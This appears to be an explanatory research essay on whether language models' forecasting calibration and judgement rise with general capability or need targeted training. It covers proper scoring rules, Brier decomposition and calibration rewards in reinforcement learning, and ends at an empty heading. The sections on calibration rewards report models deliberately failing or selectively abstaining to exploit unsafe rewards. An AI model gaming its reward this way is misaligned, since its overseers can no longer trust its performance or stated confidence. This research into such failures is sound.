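# Does the quality of AI judgement rise with general capability, or does it need targeted training?

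## What judgement quality is and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next, and that companies then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People also ask them questions whose answers can't yet be looked up, such as how likely a ceasefire is to hold until spring, what inflation will be next quarter, or whether to accept a job offer. The model's answer to such a question is a judgement. *Judgement quality* is how accurate the model's probabilities and forecasts turn out to be, and how well its advice works.

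Models have improved very quickly at programming, mathematics and examinations. Broad performance across such tests is their *general capability*. It is much less clear whether their judgement improves along with it. A system that knows more and reasons better may also forecast better, with no special effort from its developers. Or good judgement may need *targeted training*, which changes the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) using data or rewards aimed at forecasting, calibration or advice. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and build a *scaffold*, a program around the model that runs searches, writes prompts, samples many answers and combines them. More than one of these may improve judgement, so the question is how much each contributes, and to which part of judgement.

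The answer matters because people who rely on a forecast usually have to act before they can check it, and until then they have only the model's general reputation to go on. If judgement rises with capability, they can sensibly pick the strongest available model. If it does not, high marks in mathematics are weak evidence that a model's probabilities are reliable, and a bank or a health ministry should ask for separate tests of the model's judgement. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForecastBench*, the paper behind a running benchmark of questions about future events, that economic forecasts influence investment and hiring, and that forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic prompted local lockdowns in early 2020.

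### Calibration, accuracy and advice

"Good judgement" covers at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who knows only that and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Calibration doesn't even require knowledge of the subject. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) cites a 1998 theorem that there is a procedure whose forecasts become calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are.

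*Forecasting accuracy* is how close the forecast probabilities are to what happened. It requires both calibration and *resolution*, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

The *quality of advice* depends on how it affects the person who receives it. That person may ignore or misread an accurate probability, or the probability may answer a question that does not bear on their decision. Flawed advice can even help, as the title of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports. If a person habitually overstates their confidence, an adviser that errs in the opposite direction might pull them towards the right level. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, while most of the company's clients need a distribution over several outcomes or over a number, with reasons attached. Good Judgment has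 a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells forecasts made by superforecasters, people with a documented record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the company's trial runs, models also struggled to write usable forecasting questions, sometimes presupposing data that do not exist.

### The scores

For a yes/no event, let $p$ be the stated probability and $y$ the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The most common measure, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between them, averaged over all questions:

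$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the error means that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event's true probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is smallest when $p = q$. A score for which honest reporting is optimal is called a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The plain distance $|p - y|$ is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is $q + p(1-2q)$, a straight line in $p$, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%,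 and a model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate.

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is

$$-\ln p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. If a forecaster gives an event 99% and it fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score 4.6. At 99.99% the Brier score barely moves, to just under 1, while the log score doubles to 9.2. At 100% it is infinite.

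Many useful forecasts concern a quantity, such as next month's case count, and need a whole distribution. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the forecaster's cumulative distribution $F$, which gives for each value $x$ the probability of an outcome at or below $x$, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

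Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the CRPS formula as a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $x$", added up over every threshold $x$. The result has the same units as the quantity being forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 and 20 an even chance each, and the truth is 20. Between 10 and 20, $F$ is 0.5 and the step is 0, so the integral is $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$. A forecaster who was certain of 10 would score 10, the full distance from the truth. Because CRPS covers all thresholds and a Brier score covers only the one in the question, the two can show opposite trends on the same forecasts.

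Research on language models relies heavily on another number, *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence $\bar p_k$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_k$ in each bin, weighting by the number of answers $n_k$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left|\bar p_k - \bar y_k\right|$$

ECE measures only calibration. In a quiz, "frequency" is the share of correct answers. The confidence may be *verbalised*, meaning that the model writes it out, or come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer.

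ForecastBench's leaderboard uses a rescaled Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the *Brier Index* as $(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}) \times 100\%$, so that always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The index is not the share of questions that a forecaster got right. They first presented it as strictly proper, but withdrew that claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which creates the incentive to exaggerate described above. Over hundreds of questions this distortion nearly vanishes, and the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, because the square root is taken only after averaging.

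### Twenty events and three forecasters

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by their stated value $p_k$, let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$, $\bar y_k$ the frequency of the event in that group, and $\bar y$ its frequency overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

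Despite its name, reliability measures error. It is the squared miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much the groups differ from the overall average, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 20 events, 14 of which happen. Forecaster A says 0.7 every time. Forecaster B says 0.9 for ten events, nine of which happen, and 0.5 for the other ten, five of which happen. Forecaster C gives the same forecasts as B, but says 1.0 instead of 0.9.

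| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ECE | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.61 |
| B: 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| C: 1.0 or 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.175 | 0.05 | infinite |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so they have the same ECE, but B's probabilities contain information that A's do not. C's probabilities contain the same information as B's but are overconfident. C has the worst ECE of the three, even though its Brier score is much better than A's.

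B is better than A and C for different reasons, so A and C need different remedies. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the reliability term equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with the frequency actually observed for it. For C, that means reading every "1.0" as "0.9", which turns C into B. A fitted correction curve, commonly the logistic curve used in *Platt scaling*, can do this without changing the forecaster. No such curve can turn A into B, because A gives all twenty events the same probability and the curve would give them all the same corrected one. Better calibration may therefore be easy to add to a model that has the underlying knowledge, whereas better resolution has to come from information or reasoning. When a study reports that training improved a Brier score, it is important to know whether the reliability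 term or the resolution term changed.

The log score column shows why the choice of measure matters. C's one failure at 100% incurs an infinite penalty, so C ranks below A, who knew only the average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules all rank a perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. They see no way around this and advise choosing a score that suits the application.

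Decisions based on these forecasts show why. Suppose an action gains 1 if the event happens and loses 4 if it does not, so it is worth taking when the probability is above 80%. Someone who follows B or C acts on the ten likelier events and gains $9 - 4 = 5$, while someone who follows A never acts and gains nothing. If the loss is 19 instead, the break-even probability rises to 95%. B's follower then doesn't act, but C's follower trusts the "100%", acts ten times and ends at $9 - 19 = -10$, which is worse than following A. Foster and Hart prove more generally that when forecasts are scored by the losses of someone who acts on them, the calibration part of the score equals that person's regret, which is the amount they could have saved by responding differently to each stated probability. They also prove that low calibration error under the Brier score guarantees low calibration error under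 every bounded proper scoring rule. There is no such guarantee that a forecaster who is more informative under one rule will be more informative under another, so which of two calibrated forecasters is more useful can depend on the user's possible gains and losses.

### Hard questions, easy questions and baselines

The uncertainty term makes raw Brier scores easy to misread. A forecaster who knows only what share of the events in a set happen scores 0.25 if that share is half, and 0.0475 if it is 5%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this term "the score to beat", and without it a Brier score of 0.05 could mean excellent foresight or none. *An IRT forecasting model* describes a related problem in human tournaments, where a forecaster's average score depends on which events they chose to forecast.

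Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes most of the trouble. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) averages the difference between two models' Brier scores on each question, then resamples the questions to get a margin of error. It uses only questions that both models answered. Filling in missing answers with 0.5 or with a model's average would bias the result, because models do not fail to answer at random. Karger and colleagues do fill in missing answers, using 0.5 for questions drawn from data series and the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets. They report that top models answer every question, so this choice mainly affects weaker models.

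The choice of baseline matters as much. Siegert scored 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature and found a CRPS of 0.138 kelvin, which recalibration improved only to 0.136. Against the long-run distribution of temperatures, the forecasts had a resolution of 0.079. Against a slightly better baseline, which took the previous summer into account, the same forecasts had a resolution of only 0.043, so nearly half of their apparent skill disappeared. For AI forecasters, the demanding baseline is a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026) splits an AI agent's lead over the market into a gain in resolution and a gain in reliability. A good market is already close to calibrated, so an agent has to beat it on resolution, and the agent's own miscalibration is subtracted from its lead. If A were the market in the example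 above, B would beat it by 0.04 and C by 0.035.

Sorting forecasts into bins also causes technical problems, including for ECE. The frequency in each bin is mostly noise when there are nearly as many bins as forecasts, but Siegert explains that with wide bins the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts. Small differences in published calibration figures therefore deserve little weight.

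### Measuring general capability

Capability is harder to define than a Brier score, and studies use several proxies for it. The oldest is size, the number of parameters (weights) in the model. It works well for families of open models that come in several sizes, but badly elsewhere, because most leading developers do not publish it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, reflects the amount of data as well as size. However, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, with estimates ranging from no change to fiftyfold. Equal compute in 2023 and 2025 therefore does not mean equal ability. Release date is always available, but it does not separate the different causes of improvement.

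The alternative is to measure performance directly and combine the results. The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research group Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one equation:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\right)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as a chain of overlapping tests connects them. The published scale has two fixed points, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for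 GPT-5. Other measures include the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a time horizon has a meaning outside the test, while the ECI lacks this because it is designed to combine many benchmarks.

The choice of aggregate index seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Both indices may still miss the same abilities. *Frontier Lag* groups the ECI's benchmarks into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these is forecasting or calibration, so a correlation between the ECI and forecasting accuracy is mostly not an artefact of how Epoch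 built the index.

Using a single number also means assuming that abilities rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues say this is false but keep the assumption for simplicity. Their equation underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a software benchmark and Gemini models' scores on a benchmark that involves images. If a company's work on coding can make a model better at it than the common scale predicts, work on judgement can do the same.

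### What each kind of study can show

Developers and researchers add to general capability in three main ways. They train the model further on data, either past questions with their outcomes or examples of well-reasoned forecasts. They build a scaffold around the model, which can include a correction to the final probabilities. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many forecasts and training strengthens whatever earned a better score once the outcomes are known. Ordinary *post-training* is the stage that turns a *base model* (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant that follows instructions, pleases raters and solves tasks. It falls between general capability and targeted training because it may change a model's probabilities a great deal, although nobody designed it with forecasting in mind.

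The simplest design gives many models the same questions and plots their accuracy against capability. This shows whether stronger models on the market forecast better, but gives little evidence of why. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared up to 29 models from seven providers, from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 114 on the ECI to Claude Opus 4.6 at 155. They point out that release date, post-training, architecture and each company's alignment practices all change together along that range. Newer models are also trained on more recent news, which helps on questions about the near future whether or not they reason any better.

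The test itself can also introduce differences between models. Models may get different search tools or different amounts of time to reason before answering. Some fail to produce a readable forecast, and Merrill and colleagues had to drop Claude 3 Haiku because none of its answers could be parsed. Others copy a forecast they are given. ForecastBench's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, found that GPT-4.5's predictions correlated at 0.994 with the market's forecast when the prompt included it. Copying the market earns a decent score but doesn't measure the model's own ability. If a question has already been resolved, a model may have seen the answer in training or may find it through search.

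Comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models across families. When a developer releases small and large versions built with the same data and methods, the comparison is close to an experiment. Ho and colleagues use Meta's Llama families in this way to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, but even there the estimated effect of compute on capability ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations. Merrill and colleagues also vary post-training. They compare base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, all forecasting the same series. This design shows the effects of size and post-training, and whether each strengthens the other. The results may not apply to other models, since they come from one company's model family, and the design can't separate the effects of the many steps that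 make up post-training.

To isolate the effect of targeted work, a researcher can give one model the same questions with and without search, or before and after training on forecasts. Any difference in accuracy is then due to that change. Such experiments give the strongest evidence that targeted work can improve judgement. They cannot show that it is *necessary*, because a later model might reach the same accuracy without it, or might gain nothing from it. To test this, researchers need to repeat the experiment at several levels of capability and see whether the benefit shrinks, holds or grows.

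Live benchmarks and tournaments use questions whose answers do not exist yet, so no model can have seen the answers. They give the cleanest measure of how accurate a system is, but it is often hard to tell from them why it is accurate, because entrants combine a model, a scaffold and sometimes special training without disclosing the mix. Testing advice requires another design, in which researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without a model's help and then measure their decisions.

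## What different training rewards should teach about uncertainty

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage scores the model's output by a different rule. Training makes high-scoring output more likely, so we can use the rules to predict which stages should produce trustworthy probabilities.

### Calibration as a by-product of predicting text

In the first stage, text prediction, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each position in a document, and training reduces the loss

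$$-\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the opening text and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens that follow it. This is the logarithmic score, added up over tokens. That score is strictly proper, so the loss is lowest when each token's probability equals the frequency with which it really follows the preceding text. Developers don't ask for calibration at this stage, but a calibrated model has a lower loss. On a multiple-choice question, where a single letter is the whole answer, calibrated tokens amount to calibrated answers.

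Open questions are harder because a model can word one answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens, so the probability of any one of them isn't the model's confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the largest group holds 70% of the samples, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

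Nakkiran and colleagues explain in three steps why text prediction should produce this kind of calibration, and only the first step has a full proof. Suppose that on some set of questions the leading answer holds 70% of the samples but is right only 60% of the time. A crude patch that cuts the leading answer to 60% whenever it has 70%, and scales up the others, would lower the loss by $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}$, or about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no patch of this kind reduces its loss.

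The second step assumes that training on text makes such easy improvements. The third concerns when a patch is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to produce fewer "Paris" answers it has to change its first word. It can do that correctly only if, before writing anything, the network already contains an estimate of how often it will answer Paris. The paper proves only weaker statements for these two steps, so the whole chain remains a conjecture that experiments can test.

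The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer in a word or a sentence should be calibrated. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working before answering, can break calibration, because the network cannot predict its final answer in advance on a problem hard enough to need the working. Post-training that uses rewards or human preferences can also break it, because the model is no longer trained to minimise a proper score. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in the last two cases, but does not rule it out.

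Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps to locate the cause. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example answers, still with the log loss. A third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which pushes a model towards the answers raters prefer, and it was badly miscalibrated.

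Base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they used chain of thought, writing out their working before answering. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples because some attempts went wrong. To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give. The results supported the mechanism, as models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well and poorly calibrated where it predicted badly, which was mostly with chain of thought.

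The most important result for the relation between capability and judgement is that calibration error did not vary with accuracy, the researchers' proxy for capability, among base models that answered directly. According to the theory, a weaker model is wrong more often, but its samples also disagree more, by an amount that matches its error rate. A stronger model is right more often and its samples agree more, so greater capability raises accuracy without changing calibration. But earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with scale, so the result may hold only for confidence measured by sampling.

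Two limits affect what this means for forecasts and advice. First, the questions must resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on a test of common misconceptions, where much of what people write is wrong. This condition is even harder to meet for forecasting questions, because the training text ends before the outcome, so calibration depends on the future resembling the past. Second, their measure doesn't cover verbalised confidence. The log loss trains a model to write "90%" where that number would plausibly appear in a document, without tying it to the model's own rate of success.

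### Rewards for correct answers

Developers commonly improve reasoning through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model also states a confidence $q$, and its answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is $p$ whether $q$ is 10% or 100%, so training puts no direct pressure on the stated confidence.

Such a reward also encourages guessing. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about several possible answers, calls this a key limitation of the method.

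The reward does push *sampled* confidence in the wrong direction. If a base model answers A in 60% of its samples and B in 40%, and these are the true chances of each being right, its expected reward is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. A model that always answers A has an expected reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours always answering A, which gives 100% sampled confidence but only 60% accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues measured overconfidence in post-trained models, as one would expect from maximising this kind of reward.

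### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

One remedy is to include the stated confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. With success probability $p$, the expected reward is

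$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model gets the highest expected reward, $p^2$, by stating $q = p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09.

Small changes to the reward can remove the second property. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could earn the maximum of 0 on every question by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Adding the correctness term does not always prevent this. If a log penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. At $p = 0.6$ this is $0.6 - 0.673 \approx -0.07$, while giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The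 model would earn more by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If a reward makes honest reporting optimal, a model never gains from deliberate errors as long as a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one when both are stated with almost no confidence. RLCR just meets this condition, because both get 0. Doubling the Brier penalty violates it. The best expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any question the model would get right less than half the time. A log penalty violates the condition at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

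Damani's group had tried some unsafe rewards without finding clear evidence that models exploited them. Tan and colleagues found such evidence on practical question sets, where models trained with unsafe rewards selectively gave up on some questions. Models trained with safe rewards were less prone to this. Safe rewards can still differ in whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. This matters when a model can't learn to report its exact chance of success, and the trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less.

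A quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues helps explain these rewards. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Stating a confidence of $c$ is like answering in every quiz whose threshold $t$ is below $c$ and abstaining in the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted mixture of such quizzes, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. RLCR corresponds to the weights $2(1-t)$. A model that maximizes its reward from the mixture gives confidences that suit both cautious and bold users.

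### What the calibration reward did in practice

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The model stated its confidence as part of its written output.

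| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the correctness reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than a coin flip at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its error rate, as it would if the model said it was 100% confident every time. On the other sets, where its accuracy hardly changed, it was worse calibrated than the base model.

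RLCR reduced calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. In Murphy's decomposition, a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a reliability term of $0.37^2 \approx 0.14$ and an uncertainty term of about 0.23. Stating 63% every time would remove the reliability term and bring the score to 0.23. A constant correction could therefore have achieved roughly 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement, and only about 0.02 came from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

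The gain only partly carried over to new subjects. A calibration error of 0.21 is about half the base model's, but stated confidence still missed actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. Training on mathematics produced a similar pattern. Calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.26 with the correctness reward, and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.49.

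Most of RLCR's effect came from the reward rather than from the prompt's instruction to reflect on uncertainty. Damani's group tested the two separately. On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model improved only from 0.37 to 0.34 when it had to analyse its own uncertainty, while the RLCR model still reached 0.09 without that analysis.

The third row of the table qualifies this result. The researchers kept the correctness-trained model unchanged and used a proper score to train a second model to predict whether the first was right. This approach came close to RLCR on HotpotQA. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments support the claim that stated confidence needs a proper score somewhere in training, but that score does not have to be part of the reward for reasoning.

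The stated confidence of Damani's base model was off by 0.53, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models of the same family were well calibrated when they measured confidence by sampling. The set-ups differ, since Damani's model reasoned before answering. Still, we would expect this contrast if text prediction calibrates a model's answers but not the confidence figures it writes about them.

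### How the learning algorithm can shift the target

If a model outputs a probability in one step, developers can train it by minimising a proper score directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes small models that return probabilities instead of text, points out that this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the added variance. A model that reasons or searches before it gives a number normally needs reinforcement learning, because the score arrives only after a long series of choices.

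A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model makes several attempts. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average is harmless. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that on average it only shrinks every update by the same factor. The division is what causes trouble when the model forecasts uncertain events.

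The reason is that all attempts at one forecast face the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on what that outcome is. Take an event with a true probability of 0.8 and a group of reports that scatter narrowly around 0.8, with standard deviation $s$. Under the Brier reward, a report $\hat p$ earns $-(1-\hat p)^2$ if the event happens. Near 0.8 this changes at a rate of $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so the rewards have a spread of $0.4s$. If the event fails to happen, the report earns $-\hat p^2$, which changes at a rate of 1.6, so the spread is $1.6s$. Dividing by the spread therefore gives four times as much weight to the cases in which the event happens. The model learns as if the probability were

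$$\frac{0.8/0.4}{0.8/0.4 + 0.2/1.6} = \frac{2}{2.125} \approx 0.94$$

The reports then rise towards 0.94. Once they reach it, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.98, and the target keeps rising towards certainty. A log reward leads to the same numbers.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a version for questions with any number of outcomes. If outcome $k$ has probability $q_k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when $k$ occurs, normalised training aims at

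$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)}$$

This equals the true distribution only if all the spreads are equal. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, so overconfidence is not inevitable. The proof covers a single update for a large group of attempts that share the same evidence, not a whole training run.

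Bereket and Leskovec found this effect in full training runs. They first used an artificial task with 20 categories of question, each with its own random probability of a "yes". After training with ordinary GRPO and a log reward, every forecast was either 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available, and the calibration error was 0.239. Without GRPO's division step, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other common algorithms also gave errors of 0.04 or less.

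Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, barely changed in either task, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Resolution got worse as well as calibration, because the model no longer separated events with a probability of 0.6 from those with 0.9. In the artificial task, the chance that a random "yes" case had a higher forecast than a random "no" case fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

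Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on real events with a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the algorithm divided by the spread, and scored them on 230 prediction-market events from March to May 2026. AlphaBet, their method for training a model to search for news and forecast events, leaves out this division. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

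| Reward in training | Brier with division | Brier without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The model scored 0.731 before any of this training, so both runs with the division made it worse. Accuracy on the most likely outcome did not differ significantly within either pair. In the decomposition, the worsening came mainly from reliability, with little change in resolution, and the forecasts had become too extreme.

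The log pair is cleaner evidence than the Brier pair. In the Brier pair, the model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, against 3 for its counterpart. Each counted as the worst possible score, which accounts for about half of the gap. In the log pair, the models gave 10 and 13 unusable answers, so almost the whole gap comes from the probabilities themselves. The published margins of error reflect the choice of events, but not how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

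When reinforcement learning produces an overconfident forecaster, the cause may therefore be one term in the algorithm rather than training on outcomes itself. Early reports of failure are weak evidence against targeted training unless they describe how the rewards were normalised.

### Predictions for general and targeted training

Ye and colleagues also prove that a forecaster's shortfall splits into an *information gap* and a *reporting gap*. The information gap is what the forecaster loses by not finding all the relevant evidence available at the time. The reporting gap is the difference between the forecast it gave and the best forecast possible from the evidence it found. A proper score penalises both.

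General training should narrow the information gap, because a model that knows more and searches better finds more relevant information, whether or not it was trained to forecast. Better reasoning should also narrow part of the reporting gap by helping the model see what the evidence implies. More capable models should therefore gain resolution, and their forecasts should become more accurate overall.

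The rest of the reporting gap arises when the model turns what the evidence implies into a stated number. Neither text prediction nor a correctness reward scores that step against the model's own record, so there is no theoretical reason for it to improve with capability. Training with a proper scoring rule should fix it, whether the rule is part of the model's reward or is used to train a separate model. Where the model is uniformly overconfident, a fitted correction curve should do almost as well.

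Quizzes can hide a model's overconfidence. If a model always claims certainty, its calibration error equals its error rate, so it appears better calibrated as it learns more answers, and nearly perfect at 95% accuracy. Forecasts reveal overconfidence more reliably, because many future events remain uncertain however much a forecaster knows. If general training teaches only accuracy, calibration should improve with capability on questions that have known answers, but much less on forecasts. This prediction would be wrong if successive models became well calibrated about future events without any training on a proper score. That is hard to establish for commercial models, because their developers seldom publish the rewards they use.

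## Stated confidence compared across models of different size

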